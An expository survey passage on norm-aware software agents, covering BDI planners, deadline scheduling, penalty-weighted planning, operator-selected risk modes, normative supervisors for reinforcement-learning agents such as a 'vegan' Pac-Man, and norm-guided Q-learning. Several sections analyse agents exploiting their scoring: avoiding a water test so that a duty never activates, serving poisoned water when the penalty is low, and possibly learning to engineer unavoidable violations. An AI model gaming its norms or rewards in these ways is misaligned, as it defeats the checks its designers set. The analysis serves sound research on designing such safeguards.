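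Suppose the flood cuts off area 4. Three instances remain, and none complies with both norms. If the agent accepts one violation, two instances qualify. One moves people into the unsafe area 2, and the other moves them to area 3 but brings in emergency services from area 5, which is one area too far away. Most people would prefer the second, but both score 0 because the formula gives every violation the same weight. A separate weight for each norm would solve this, although someone would have to choose the weights.

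Rewarding an agent for fulfilling norms can make it prefer plans that activate more norms for it to fulfil. In the flood case, the instance that scores 2 gets one of its points for obeying the evacuation ban, which became active only because the agent made area 2 unsafe. A plan that secured area 1 without endangering area 2 would fulfil only the deployment duty and score 1, so the agent would prefer the plan that endangers area 2 unless the safer one had a higher base utility. Setting f<sub>w</sub> to 0 removes this incentive, but the agent then gains nothing by fulfilling an obligation that would not expire before the plan ends.

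### What the simulation leaves out

The ν-BDI agent assumes that its actions always succeed, so it considers only their intended effects. If there is a 20% chance that a blocked road will force the evacuees into area 2, the agent still treats the evacuation to area 3 as fully compliant. Meneguzzi and colleagues explain that existing BDI architectures do not model how likely an action is to fail or what happens if it does, and they propose adding probabilities in future work. The learning agents in a later section already estimate uncertain outcomes.

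The agent also chooses an instance once and then executes it step by step. Its published control loop updates the norms in every cycle but doesn't compare them with the plans it already adopted. If area 3 floods just after the agent chooses it, the agent records a new ban and then violates it. A suitable fix would be to simulate the rest of each intention again whenever a norm becomes active.

Subgoals cause a similar problem. The formal definitions cover plans that call other plans, but the algorithm that counts violations simulates only the actions listed in the plan's own body. In the earlier plan for preparing a flat, the algorithm would miss the noise if the robot later chose to vacuum.

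### Deadlines and priorities in N-2APL and N-Jason

ν-BDI evaluates an instance as if the agent had nothing else to do. An agent with several intentions may be able to comply with each of its norms separately but not have time for all of them. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan addressed this problem in 2012 with N-2APL, an extension of the agent programming language 2APL. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, an N-2APL agent uses priorities and deadlines to decide which goals to achieve and which norms to meet.

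One way to build such a schedule is to consider the tasks from the highest priority to the lowest. The agent keeps a task only if it can still finish all the tasks it has kept by their deadlines, taking the most urgent first. Suppose it is nine in the evening and the cleaning robot has four tasks:

| Task | Priority | Duration | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the smoke alarms (obligation) | 5 | 10 minutes | 10:00 | finished at 9:10 |
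| Water the plants (obligation) | 4 | 30 minutes | 11:00 | finished at 10:20 |
| Vacuum the hall (goal) | 3 | 40 minutes | 10:00 | finished at 9:50 |
| Empty the bin (goal) | 2 | 20 minutes | 10:00 | dropped |

Watering the plants has a higher priority than vacuuming, but the robot vacuums first because the plants can wait until after ten. It does not empty the bin, because doing so after vacuuming would take until 10:10.

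Obligations and goals compete in the same schedule, so the robot can also drop an obligation and accept the sanction. If vacuuming had priority 6 and took the full hour, the robot would miss the smoke-alarm test. Under a strict priority order, as in BOID, several less important tasks cannot outweigh a more important one.

An N-2APL programmer can mark a plan as atomic, and the agent then never interleaves it with another atomic plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe the scheduling problem as tractable, which means the agent can solve it in a reasonable amount of time. They also list restrictions that help explain why. N-2APL has no conditional obligations or prohibitions, and its prohibitions have no deadlines, so it cannot directly express a ban on noise that ends at seven in the morning.

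N-Jason adds deadlines and priorities to Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak(L), and is designed for agents that receive new norms while running. This kind of scheduling solves a different problem from ν-BDI's simulation. A scheduler could ensure that the evacuation finished on time without detecting that isolating area 1 had made the destination unsafe. An agent that has to act safely and on time needs both scheduling and simulation.

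### Weighing goals and penalties over a whole plan

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) includes time and consequences in the same model. Its agent builds plans from individual actions instead of drawing them from a plan library. Each action has preconditions, effects and a duration, and actions can overlap if their conditions and effects do not contradict one another.

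The agent can have several conflicting goals, and each goal has a value. A norm is a tuple ⟨d_o, a<sub>con</sub>, a<sub>sub</sub>, dl, c⟩, where d_o marks it as an obligation or a prohibition, a<sub>con</sub> is the action that activates it, a<sub>sub</sub> is the action it requires or forbids, dl is the time limit, and c is the penalty for violating it. The utility of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it violates.

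In Shams and colleagues' earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. Two norms apply:

- The agent must not start to build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock. The penalty is 5.
- The agent must stop distributing water within 2 time units of detecting poison in it. The penalty is 10.

A plan that achieves both goals and complies with both norms has a utility of 25 + 18 = 43. If the agent starts the shelter too early, the utility falls to 38. The formula doesn't count time, so an agent that can achieve the same goals by waiting has no reason to break the shelter rule. In a real emergency, people without shelter would probably want the delay to count as well.

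The water norm creates a harder conflict, because the hospital goal requires water. Suppose the agent detects poison and cannot run the hospital without violating the norm. If it complies, it achieves only the camp goal, for a utility of 18. If it keeps distributing the water, it achieves both goals and pays the penalty, for a utility of 43 − 10 = 33. It therefore supplies the hospital with poisoned water and counts the goal as achieved. To prevent this, the designer must raise the penalty above 25 or add clean water to the goal's requirements. Shams and colleagues argue that an agent is sometimes better off violating a norm to achieve an important goal, but their argument depends on values and penalties that reflect the actual stakes.

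The model also allows agents to avoid norms. The duty to stop the water becomes active only if the agent's plan includes detecting poison. Unless something else requires the agent to test the water, it can leave out the test without losing anything. A further norm obliging the agent to test the water would remove this loophole.

Shams and colleagues let the designer decide whether a norm concerns the start of an action or its completion, which matters for actions that take time. In one of their examples, the agent must not block the main road within 5 time units of detecting an earthquake, and it violates this norm only if it both starts and finishes blocking the road within that period. The agent could therefore comply by starting just before the time limit and finishing just after it.

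A sequence of actions counts as a plan only if it achieves at least one goal. If the only plan achieved the camp goal but incurred penalties of 20, its utility would be −2, and the agent would still select it because doing nothing does not count as a plan. A designer could avoid this by adding an empty plan with a utility of 0.

Shams and colleagues implement the model in Answer Set Programming, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for every solution. They prove that the program is sound and complete, so it finds every plan the model allows and nothing else. The proof guarantees that the agent finds the best plan according to its numbers, but not that those numbers are right.

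### Letting a person choose how strictly to comply

A person can instead decide when violations are acceptable. In *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025), a human controller can switch the agent between Safe, Normal and Risky modes while it is working.

Their main example is a robot in a small mine with nine locations. It has to collect gold, silver and iron, and a norm requires it to collect them in that order. In Safe mode, it may move only through low-risk locations. Normal mode also allows medium-risk locations, and Risky mode ignores all the norms. In one scenario, the planner produces these results:

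| Mode | Order of collection | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | gold, silver, iron | 14 |
| Normal | gold, silver, iron | 12 |
| Risky | silver, iron, gold | 7 |
| Safe, then Normal from step 3 and Risky from step 7 | gold, silver, iron | 10 |

The robot that changes modes collects the ores in the required order, because it already has the gold and silver when the controller selects Risky mode. It saves two moves by taking a direct route through a location that the Normal robot avoids.

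Each time the mode changes, the planner replans from the current step. It judges earlier actions by the mode that applied at the time, so a return to Safe mode does not turn earlier risks into violations. Because the agent cannot predict mode changes, Glaze and Inclezan divide its goal into subgoals, so that it does as much as its current mode allows and then waits. In a scenario where the silver is in a medium-risk location, a robot in Safe mode collects the gold and then waits indefinitely unless the controller intervenes.

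This arrangement leaves the decision to violate a norm with the controller, who may have information that the robot lacks. But the modes are coarse, so a controller who wants to let the robot take one dangerous shortcut has to select Risky mode, which also suspends the rule about the order of the ores. The controller would have more precise control if they could let the robot ignore a single norm.

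The modes also rank plans differently, though all three put the number of completed subgoals first. Safe mode then maximises the percentage of actions that the norms explicitly permit, and considers plan length last. Normal mode puts a short plan ahead of these percentages. Ranking a percentage above length could encourage detours. If 8 of 10 actions are explicitly permitted, adding 10 pointless but explicitly permitted moves raises the figure from 80% to 90%. Minimising the number of actions without explicit permission would avoid this.

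Glaze and Inclezan measure running times, unlike Meneguzzi and colleagues. In one mining scenario, planning averaged 1.68 seconds in Safe mode, 1.38 in Normal mode and 0.18 in Risky mode. Changing from Safe to Normal raised the total to 2.64 seconds because the system had to plan twice. In a second test domain, planning took about 7 to 10 seconds, and a run with one change of mode took 13 to 16. These times would be acceptable for a slow robot or a simulation, but a mine with only nine locations is a very small test.

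Six people also tried the software. On average, they rated it 5 out of 5 for ease of changing modes and 4.5 for how well they understood the resulting plans. The study did not test whether they would choose the right mode in an emergency, which is the harder part of the controller's job.

### Norms as motives

The planners described so far use norms to judge plans for goals that the agent already has. Kammler, Mellema and Dignum argue in *Agents dealing with Norms and Regulations* that this is too narrow for simulations of human society, because norms also lead people to form new goals. Their example is a pandemic rule that limits the number of guests in a restaurant. A simulation that treats the rule only as a restriction predicts that the owner will lose income and eventually go bankrupt, whereas a real owner would look for ways to make up the loss.

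In their architecture, an agent has needs, which work like containers that slowly empty. The agent refills them by achieving goals. Its values determine which needs are most urgent and which goals it prefers. The restaurant owner values power and achievement most, so making money is an urgent need. When the limit on guests threatens this need, the owner adopts the goal of cutting costs and uses cheaper meat in dishes such as goulash, where the sauce hides the difference. The owner complies with the rule, but customers get worse food. A planner that only removed plans with too many guests would not predict this effect.

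An agent uses the same values to decide whether to violate a norm. If a planned action conflicts with a norm, the agent compares the values that the norm promotes with its own priorities. The limit on guests promotes safety, which matters little to the owner, so the owner lets in a group of regular customers who arrive with an extra colleague. An agent that finds a violation unacceptable looks for another action, then for another plan, and gives up the goal if it finds neither.

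Values alone seem too simple an explanation for such decisions. An owner who cares mainly about money would also consider the chance of a fine, as the self-interested agents in an earlier section do. Kammler and colleagues include a punishment in the definition of a norm and say that an agent can consider other factors, such as trust in the government, but the owner in the restaurant example compares only values and the need for income.

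*Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* (Kammler, 2025) develops the approach into PBADA, an architecture in which agents can obey, circumvent or violate a norm. The thesis tests PBADA on a simulated town of restaurants and guests under three conditions: no active norm, agents that always obey, and agents that respond in different ways. Norms are explicit objects, so a decision maker could change a rule during a simulation and watch how the agents react.

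The agents of Kammler and colleagues also plan differently, using plan patterns, which are sequences of landmarks. A landmark is a state the agent must reach on the way to its goal, and the pattern does not specify how. The owner's landmark is to have collected information about all the meat dishes. The agent chooses the actions for each landmark only when it comes to that part of the plan, using what it then knows. If an action has become impossible, it looks for another that serves the same purpose, such as ordering a similar beer when the usual one has run out. It can also store a pattern and reuse it in familiar situations, which is how the architecture represents habits.

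Landmarks would help with the weakness in ν-BDI's control loop. A landmark plan for the flood might require only that area 1 is closed, then everyone leaves it, and then emergency services arrive. The agent would choose a destination when the evacuation began, so it could avoid area 3 if that area had flooded by then. But it could not check the whole plan for compliance beforehand, and it might close area 1 and then find that every remaining destination was unsafe.

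## Supervisors that limit the actions a policy may take

A planning agent can check its plan against its norms before it acts, but a learned policy has only a Q-value for each action in the current state. A designer can make a trained policy comply with norms without retraining it by adding a normative supervisor. This separate module determines which of the agent's possible actions comply, and the policy then chooses among them.

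If A(s) is the set of actions possible in state s, and L(s) ⊆ A(s) is the set of legal ones, the agent takes the action

π<sub>L</sub>(s) = argmax<sub>a ∈ L(s)</sub> Q(s, a)

which is the legal action with the highest Q-value. Suppose the cleaning robot gives vacuuming a Q-value of 10 and sweeping a Q-value of 6. Before ten in the evening both are legal, so it vacuums. After ten the supervisor removes vacuuming from the set, and the robot sweeps. Its Q-values stay the same throughout, so if the residents abolished the quiet rule, the robot would go back to vacuuming that same night.

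### From a game state to a legal set

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a module for an agent that plays Pac-Man (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The agent earns points by eating food pellets in a maze and loses if a ghost catches it. Eating either of two "power pellets" scares the ghosts for a while, during which Pac-Man earns 200 points for each ghost it eats. The main norm, which makes Pac-Man "vegan", forbids it to eat ghosts.

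The policy knows nothing about eating as a concept. It has only positions and five actions: North, South, East, West and Stop. Constitutive norms therefore have to connect the two levels. With Pac-Man on square (2,3) and a scared ghost on (2,5), one decision runs as follows:

1. The agent passes on the positions, the fact that the ghost is scared, and the list of possible actions.
2. A translator turns these into logical facts and adds the constitutive norms for this state. Moving North would take Pac-Man to (2,4), right beside the ghost, so the ghost counts as in range to the north. With a scared ghost in range there, a ban on eating ghosts implies a ban on moving North.
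3. A theorem prover called SPINdle combines the facts with the norms and derives that Pac-Man must not move North.
4. The supervisor removes North and returns the other possible actions as the legal set.
5. The policy takes the one with the highest Q-value.

Neufeld and colleagues choose to treat any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as a violation, even though the ghost might move away and going North would then be harmless.

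The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defeater can block a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion of its own. For the cleaning robot, the ban on noise at night could be a defeasible rule and the exception for emergencies a defeater, so that an emergency lifts the ban without obliging the robot to make noise. To oblige it to sound an alarm, the designer would write a second defeasible rule and rank it above the first. The prover derives an obligation if some applicable rule supports it and every contrary rule either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one.

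#### When no action is legal

Sometimes every possible action violates a norm. The supervisor then tests each action by assuming that the agent is obliged to take it, and counts how many norms still apply and how many the assumption defeats:

score = applied − defeated

If three norms are relevant, an action that violates one of them scores 2 − 1 = 1, and an action that violates two scores 1 − 2 = −1. The policy chooses among the actions with the highest score. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a principle that the Indian philosopher Kumārila discussed in the seventh century. When commands in the Vedas conflict, the principle is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

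Like the equal weights in ν-BDI, this count does not reflect how serious each violation is. It also depends on how the designer writes the norms. If the same ban appears in the house rules and the lease, breaking it counts twice.

A designer can guide the fallback with a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only once the agent has violated another obligation. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In a position where Pac-Man could not avoid the risk of eating a ghost, the supervisor then recommended only Stop, because moving would have violated both norms.

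### Results in Pac-Man

The first tests covered 100 games each. Without the supervisor, a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate 1.7 of them per game. Under the vegan norm the same policy ate none, and its share of games won rose from 87% to 92%. The 2022 tests gave the agent more training and ran for 1,000 games each:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
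|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid whole areas around power pellets | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and hardly affected how often the agent won. The average score fell by 398 points, about 339 of which were bonuses for ghosts the agent no longer ate.

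Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, all in positions where it had no legal move. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such positions arise only when Pac-Man is between two ghosts with no side exit or in a dead end with a ghost at the opening. In the earlier tests they also found a case that the supervisor missed. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared and Pac-Man eats it. The move counted as legal because the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked it.

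In the last two rows of the table, the norm interferes with the task. In the final row, some of the food lies inside the forbidden areas, so Pac-Man can't win without a violation. The losses in the row above are more surprising, since Pac-Man doesn't need the power pellets to win. It loses partly because forbidding the power pellets' squares creates four new dead ends, and partly because the policy does not account for the ban. The policy keeps recommending the route through the power pellet, and when the supervisor blocks that move, the next-ranked action may be to stand still until a ghost arrives.

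The cleaning robot shows how a supervised policy can end up choosing to do nothing. Suppose the robot can also wait beside the spilled cereal, and that it discounts rewards by 10% per step. Vacuuming has a Q-value of 10 and sweeping has 6. Waiting has 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the policy would normally vacuum at the next step. After 10 p.m. the supervisor removes vacuuming, which leaves waiting with the highest Q-value among the legal actions. The robot therefore chooses to wait at every step until 7 a.m.

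Choosing the legal action with the highest Q-value ensures that each step is legal, if any legal step exists. But it doesn't give the best policy that complies with the norms, because the Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the agent will follow its unrestricted policy afterwards.

### A legal step into a dead end

The same short horizon can lead an agent to violate a norm. Suppose the cleaning robot is forbidden to make noise from ten o'clock and forbidden to leave cleaning fluid on the floor once it has finished scrubbing. Each step takes a minute.

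- 9:58. The robot can spread the fluid (Q-value 8) or wait (Q-value 3). Neither violates a norm, so it spreads the fluid.
- 9:59. The fluid has to soak until ten, and all the robot can do meanwhile is scrub. Scrubbing is quiet and legal.
- 10:00. The robot can pump up the fluid, which is loud, or leave it on the floor. Both are illegal.

The legal set is now empty, and the two actions get the same score because each violates one norm and complies with the other. The policy breaks the tie by Q-value, so it probably runs the pump and wakes the neighbours. The important decision came at 9:58, when the supervisor allowed both actions.

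One remedy is to write a norm against entering the dead end. Neufeld and colleagues did this after reading the supervisor's violation reports, which record the state of the game whenever no legal action exists. They marked several places in the maze as dangerous and forbade Pac-Man to enter them when a ghost was near. In the first tests, under the milder norm that protects only blue ghosts, this reduced the number of blue ghosts eaten from one in 100 games to none. In the longer tests, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra norm. The remedy is sensible, but these results are weak evidence for it. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that a designer cannot always find suitable rules.

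The other remedy is to look ahead, as in a related technique called shielding. Before the agent starts work, this technique computes a "shield" that keeps it out of unsafe states. In one method, the designer's program starts with all states and removes those with no legal action. It then removes any state in which every legal action might lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. In the example, the program removes the state at 10:00 first, then the one at 9:59. It keeps the state at 9:58 because the robot can still wait, but the shield prevents the robot from spreading the fluid at that point.

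This requires a model of what each action can lead to, which the Pac-Man supervisor doesn't have. A shield computed in advance must also be recomputed when the norms change. Neufeld and colleagues add that linear temporal logic, the language in which designers usually specify shields, cannot properly express contrary-to-duty obligations. These obligations are most needed by an agent that may end up in a dead end anyway.

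### Jiminy and the question of whose norms

The supervisors described so far are given their norms. A device in a home, however, is subject to the norms of its owner, its manufacturer and the legal system, and these may conflict. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a supervisor that holds a separate set of norms for each of these stakeholders.

Jiminy first checks whether a situation is morally sensitive for any stakeholder. If it isn't, the agent acts as usual. If it is, and one option satisfies every stakeholder's norms, Jiminy recommends that option. In Liao and colleagues' example, a system that manages a hospital detects smoke and can sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station. If all the stakeholders' norms favour the alarm, Jiminy recommends sounding it. If no option satisfies all the norms, Jiminy turns the norms into arguments and works out which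 to accept.

#### Argumentation graphs

An argumentation graph is a pair (𝒜, ℛ), where 𝒜 is a set of arguments and ℛ records which argument attacks which. Take three arguments about the cleaning robot at midnight:

- C: The robot should stay quiet, because it is after ten.
- B: The quiet rule doesn't apply, because the fire alarm is ringing.
- A: The alarm is only a test, so there is no emergency.

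A attacks B, and B attacks C. To find the grounded accepted set, Jiminy accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats this with what remains. Nothing attacks A, so Jiminy accepts A and rejects B. B was the only argument attacking C, so Jiminy then accepts C. The grounded accepted set is {A, C}, and the robot stays quiet.

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A set is complete if its members do not attack one another and it contains exactly the arguments it defends. The grounded accepted set is the smallest complete set.

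If the ringing is also evidence that this is not a test, then B attacks A in return. Every argument now has an attacker, so the procedure has no unattacked argument to start from and the grounded accepted set is empty. Someone could still consistently hold either {A, C} or {B}. These are the preferred accepted sets, meaning they are complete and as large as possible. The grounded set is cautious because it leaves such disputes open, but an agent that has to act needs some way to choose between the preferred sets.

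#### The smart home

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, an earlier version of the proposal, apply this to a house that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The debate has five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | parents | This is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and then it should not call the police. | B |
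| B | law | This is illegal behaviour, so the house should call the police. | A, C |
| C | manufacturer | The house should serve its customers and protect their privacy, so it should not call the police. | B |
| D | teenager | If the smoking is medical, it does not count as illegal. | B |
| E | observation | The smoking is recreational. | D |

Nothing attacks E, so Jiminy accepts it and rejects D. The procedure then stops because B is in mutual conflict with both A and C. The grounded accepted set is {E}, which does not determine whether the house calls the police. The two preferred accepted sets are {B, E}, under which the house calls the police, and {A, C, E}, under which it does not.

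Liao and colleagues choose between the competing arguments by the values behind each norm. They assume that legality ranks first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers, and health. Under their "democratic" principle, one set of values ranks at least as high as another if, for every value in the second set, the first contains one that is at least as important. The law's argument rests on legality, the highest-ranked value, so the house calls the police.

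Liao and colleagues' "elitist" principle gives a tie, because it compares the sets by their least important values and both contain health, the lowest value in the order. The law's side contains health only because they label its norm with health as well as legality. Without that label, this principle would favour the police too, so a single label can determine whether the house has a clear answer.

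Under the democratic principle, no combination of lower-ranked values could outweigh legality. The 2023 version drops the fixed order because stakeholders may never agree on one. Liao and colleagues point out that few people would buy a device that reported every offence they committed.

Instead, Jiminy tries three methods in turn. It first puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, where one stakeholder's argument may defeat another's. If that leaves a dilemma, it merges the norms, so that an argument can use norms from several stakeholders. Liao and colleagues illustrate this with a smart speaker. Under the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally, and under the law's norms, a company doing business there must comply with European data protection rules. The speaker's duty to comply follows only from both sets of norms together, and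 it conflicts with the manufacturer's own norm that the speaker should collect data without permission when it detects a threat.

Jiminy uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in a context only if both methods fail. For instance, a rule might put the law ahead of the manufacturer when lives are at risk. This seems better than using one ranking in every context, but whoever writes the rules has considerable power over the outcome. More than one accepted set can also remain after all three methods.

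The graph does make the decision easy to explain. If the parents asked why the house called the police, it could show them the law's argument, the observation that ruled out medical use, and the value that decided the dispute. Parents who still objected would know which norm or priority they disagreed with.

### A trained classifier in place of norms

A supervisor does not need written norms if it can recognise bad actions another way. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a language model they had trained to predict moral judgements. Liao and colleagues' advisor is also named after Jiminy Cricket but works differently. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tested agents in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "open the door". Annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games'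 code and marking what was morally good or bad, and how seriously. These annotations were used to evaluate the agents, not to train them.

The basic agent used one language model to suggest commands and learned Q-values for them. Hendrycks and colleagues then lowered the Q-value of any command that the moral classifier flagged:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the context, a is the action and f(a) is the classifier's score for how immoral the action is. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. With γ = 10, the penalty was large enough to amount to a ban. If killing a lizard has a Q-value of 5 and leaving it alone has a Q-value of 3, the penalty reduces the first to −5 and the agent leaves the lizard alone. If the classifier flags every available command, they all lose 10 and the agent takes the one it would have chosen without the penalty,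 so the formula needs no separate fallback rule.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| With the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| With the annotators' own labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Hendrycks and colleagues report a 64% reduction in immorality, but the averages fall from 3.13 to 1.90, which is a 39% reduction. They conclude that the method doesn't sacrifice performance, but this holds only for agents that complete less than 4% of a game. The expert walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions and still score 14.12 for immorality, so finishing these games seems to require some bad behaviour. An agent able to finish them might therefore lose much more performance from a ban on immoral actions.

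Using the annotators' labels almost eliminated immoral actions, which suggests that the weak part was the classifier, not the formula. The classifier was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions. It also judged each command as an isolated sentence, such as "I take the lamp", without information about who owned the lamp. The Pac-Man supervisor could make this kind of distinction because its constitutive norms specify the circumstances in which an action counts as a violation. However, the classifier didn't need such norms, which would be impractical to write for every command in 25 adventure games.

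Penalising the reward during training was less effective than lowering the Q-values, leaving immorality at 1.26 even with the annotators' labels. Hendrycks and colleagues note that penalising the reward has the advantage that it can take an action's consequences into account, since the reward comes after the action.

### Reasoning time and replaceable norms

A supervisor has to finish its check before every action. In the vegan tests, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97. The fallback, which runs when no action is legal, took 45.6 milliseconds on average and at most 114. These times are fine for a game that waits for the next move. But a robot that makes ten decisions a second has only 100 milliseconds for each, so the slowest fallback would come too late.

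The Pac-Man problem was also small, with five actions and rarely more than 50 rules. SPINdle's running time grows only in proportion to the number of rules and the facts in them, which is good for this kind of reasoning. But the fallback runs the prover once for each action. A robot with ten speeds and 36 directions would need 360 runs, which would take more than three seconds at 9 milliseconds each, about the rate in Pac-Man. The number of preferred accepted sets in a debate can grow faster still. Ten separate two-sided disputes give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 of them, although the grounded set remains quick to compute. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call integrating such logics into learning agents effectively and efficiently an open problem.

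In return, people can read the norms and change them without retraining the agent. Neufeld and colleagues deleted a single rule to let the vegan Pac-Man eat orange ghosts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor that replaces the prover with another reasoner, DLV. An agent that had learned the norm through its rewards would need retraining whenever the norm changed, and would not necessarily comply any better. Neufeld and colleagues compare their supervised agents with a vegan Pac-Man that Noothigattu and colleagues trained in 2019. That agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game, while the supervised ones ate 0.02 or 0.043, depending on the policy.

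A readable norm can still have unforeseen effects. Neufeld and colleagues tried a version in which Pac-Man could eat ghosts freely once it had violated the ban. The agent committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. They suggest that the extra rewards had taught it to get into positions where a violation was unavoidable. This explanation works only if the agent was still learning under the new norms, because a finished policy could not have learned this. The increase might also be due to chance, since the ordinary vegan agent ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. If the explanation is right, a supervisor that checks only actions leaves the agent free to benefit from its violations. Neufeld and colleagues propose withholding such rewards during learning, which would make the norms part of what the policy learns.

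## Policies that learn to avoid violations

A supervisor that checked only the next action let the cleaning robot spread fluid at 9:58, which left the robot with only two options at 10:00, both illegal. A policy can avoid such situations without a supervisor if it learns during training which actions lead to violations later.

### A second value for every action

Q-learning is a common method for learning Q-values by trial and error. The agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward R(s, a), arrives in state s′ and corrects its estimate:

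Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The square brackets contain the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected. The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how far the agent moves its estimate towards the new finding. The discount factor γ, also from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the robot expects 4 from sweeping, receives a reward of 2, and expects 5 from the best action in the next state. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new finding is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, so the robot raises its estimate to 4 + 0.5 × (6.5 − 4) = 5.25.

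Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) introduced a norm-guided agent that learns two Q-values for each action. In Alcaraz's description of this agent, every state has labels, such as "fence" and "red fence". A constitutive norm establishes that a red fence is not a white one, and a regulative norm requires every fence to be white, so the agent commits a violation when it enters a state with both labels. After each action, the agent receives a reward and a count of violations. It learns Q<sub>R</sub> from the reward and Q<sub>V</sub> from the count. Each violation counts as −1, so a Q<sub>V</sub> of −2 means two predicted violations.

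The agent then chooses by lexicographic selection. It keeps the actions with the highest Q<sub>V</sub>, and among these it takes the one with the highest Q<sub>R</sub>. Alcaraz gives the example of an autonomous taxi that has to pick up a customer at the roadside in a city. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi must not stop on the road because there is a parking space nearby.

| Action | Q<sub>R</sub> | Q<sub>V</sub> |
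|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The first step leaves only 30 and 50 km/h. The second selects 50 km/h, which gets the taxi to the parking space sooner. If every action led to a violation, the agent would take the one with the fewest expected violations.

Q<sub>V</sub> solves the problem with the cleaning fluid because it covers the future as well as the next step. Both actions at ten o'clock have a Q<sub>V</sub> of −1. Scrubbing at 9:59 leads to one of them, so it also has a Q<sub>V</sub> of −1, as does spreading the fluid at 9:58. Waiting at 9:58 has a Q<sub>V</sub> of 0, so the robot waits, even though spreading the fluid has the higher Q<sub>R</sub>.

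The robot discovers violations by committing them, so it has to fall into the trap several times before it learns to avoid it. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a block of flats where people are asleep.

Alcaraz's update rule for Q<sub>R</sub> takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, including those the agent will reject because of Q<sub>V</sub>. Taken literally, the rule would repeat a mistake of the supervised robot, which waited beside the spilled cereal all night because it valued waiting as if it could vacuum a moment later. The solution is to replace the maximum with the Q<sub>R</sub> value of the action that lexicographic selection would choose in the next state. Waiting would then be worth at most 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, the value of sweeping a step later, so the robot would sweep at once for 6. Alcaraz's taxis do learn to finish their trips, so the program may already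 work this way.

Neufeld also proposed a less strict version with thresholds. Suppose three actions have Q<sub>V</sub> values of 0, −1 and −0.2 and Q<sub>R</sub> values of 10, 20 and 15. Under strict selection, the agent takes the first action. With a threshold of −0.3 for Q<sub>V</sub>, the first and third actions pass, and the agent takes the third because its Q<sub>R</sub> is higher. If no action passes, the agent chooses from those with the highest Q<sub>V</sub>.

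### Would a fixed penalty do the same?

Instead of using Q<sub>V</sub>, a designer could subtract a penalty p from the reward for each violation. In the taxi example, stopping on the road is then worth 100 − p, and driving on to the parking space at 50 km/h is worth 60. The taxi therefore makes the same choice as under lexicographic selection only if p exceeds 40. With a penalty of 30, for example, stopping is worth 70, so the taxi still stops on the road.

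Alcaraz advises against penalties because, if the reward is unbounded, a large enough reward could always make a violation worthwhile. This argument holds for the score in a game that never ends, for example, but most designers set the rewards themselves and can limit them. If no action earns more than 100 points and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,000.

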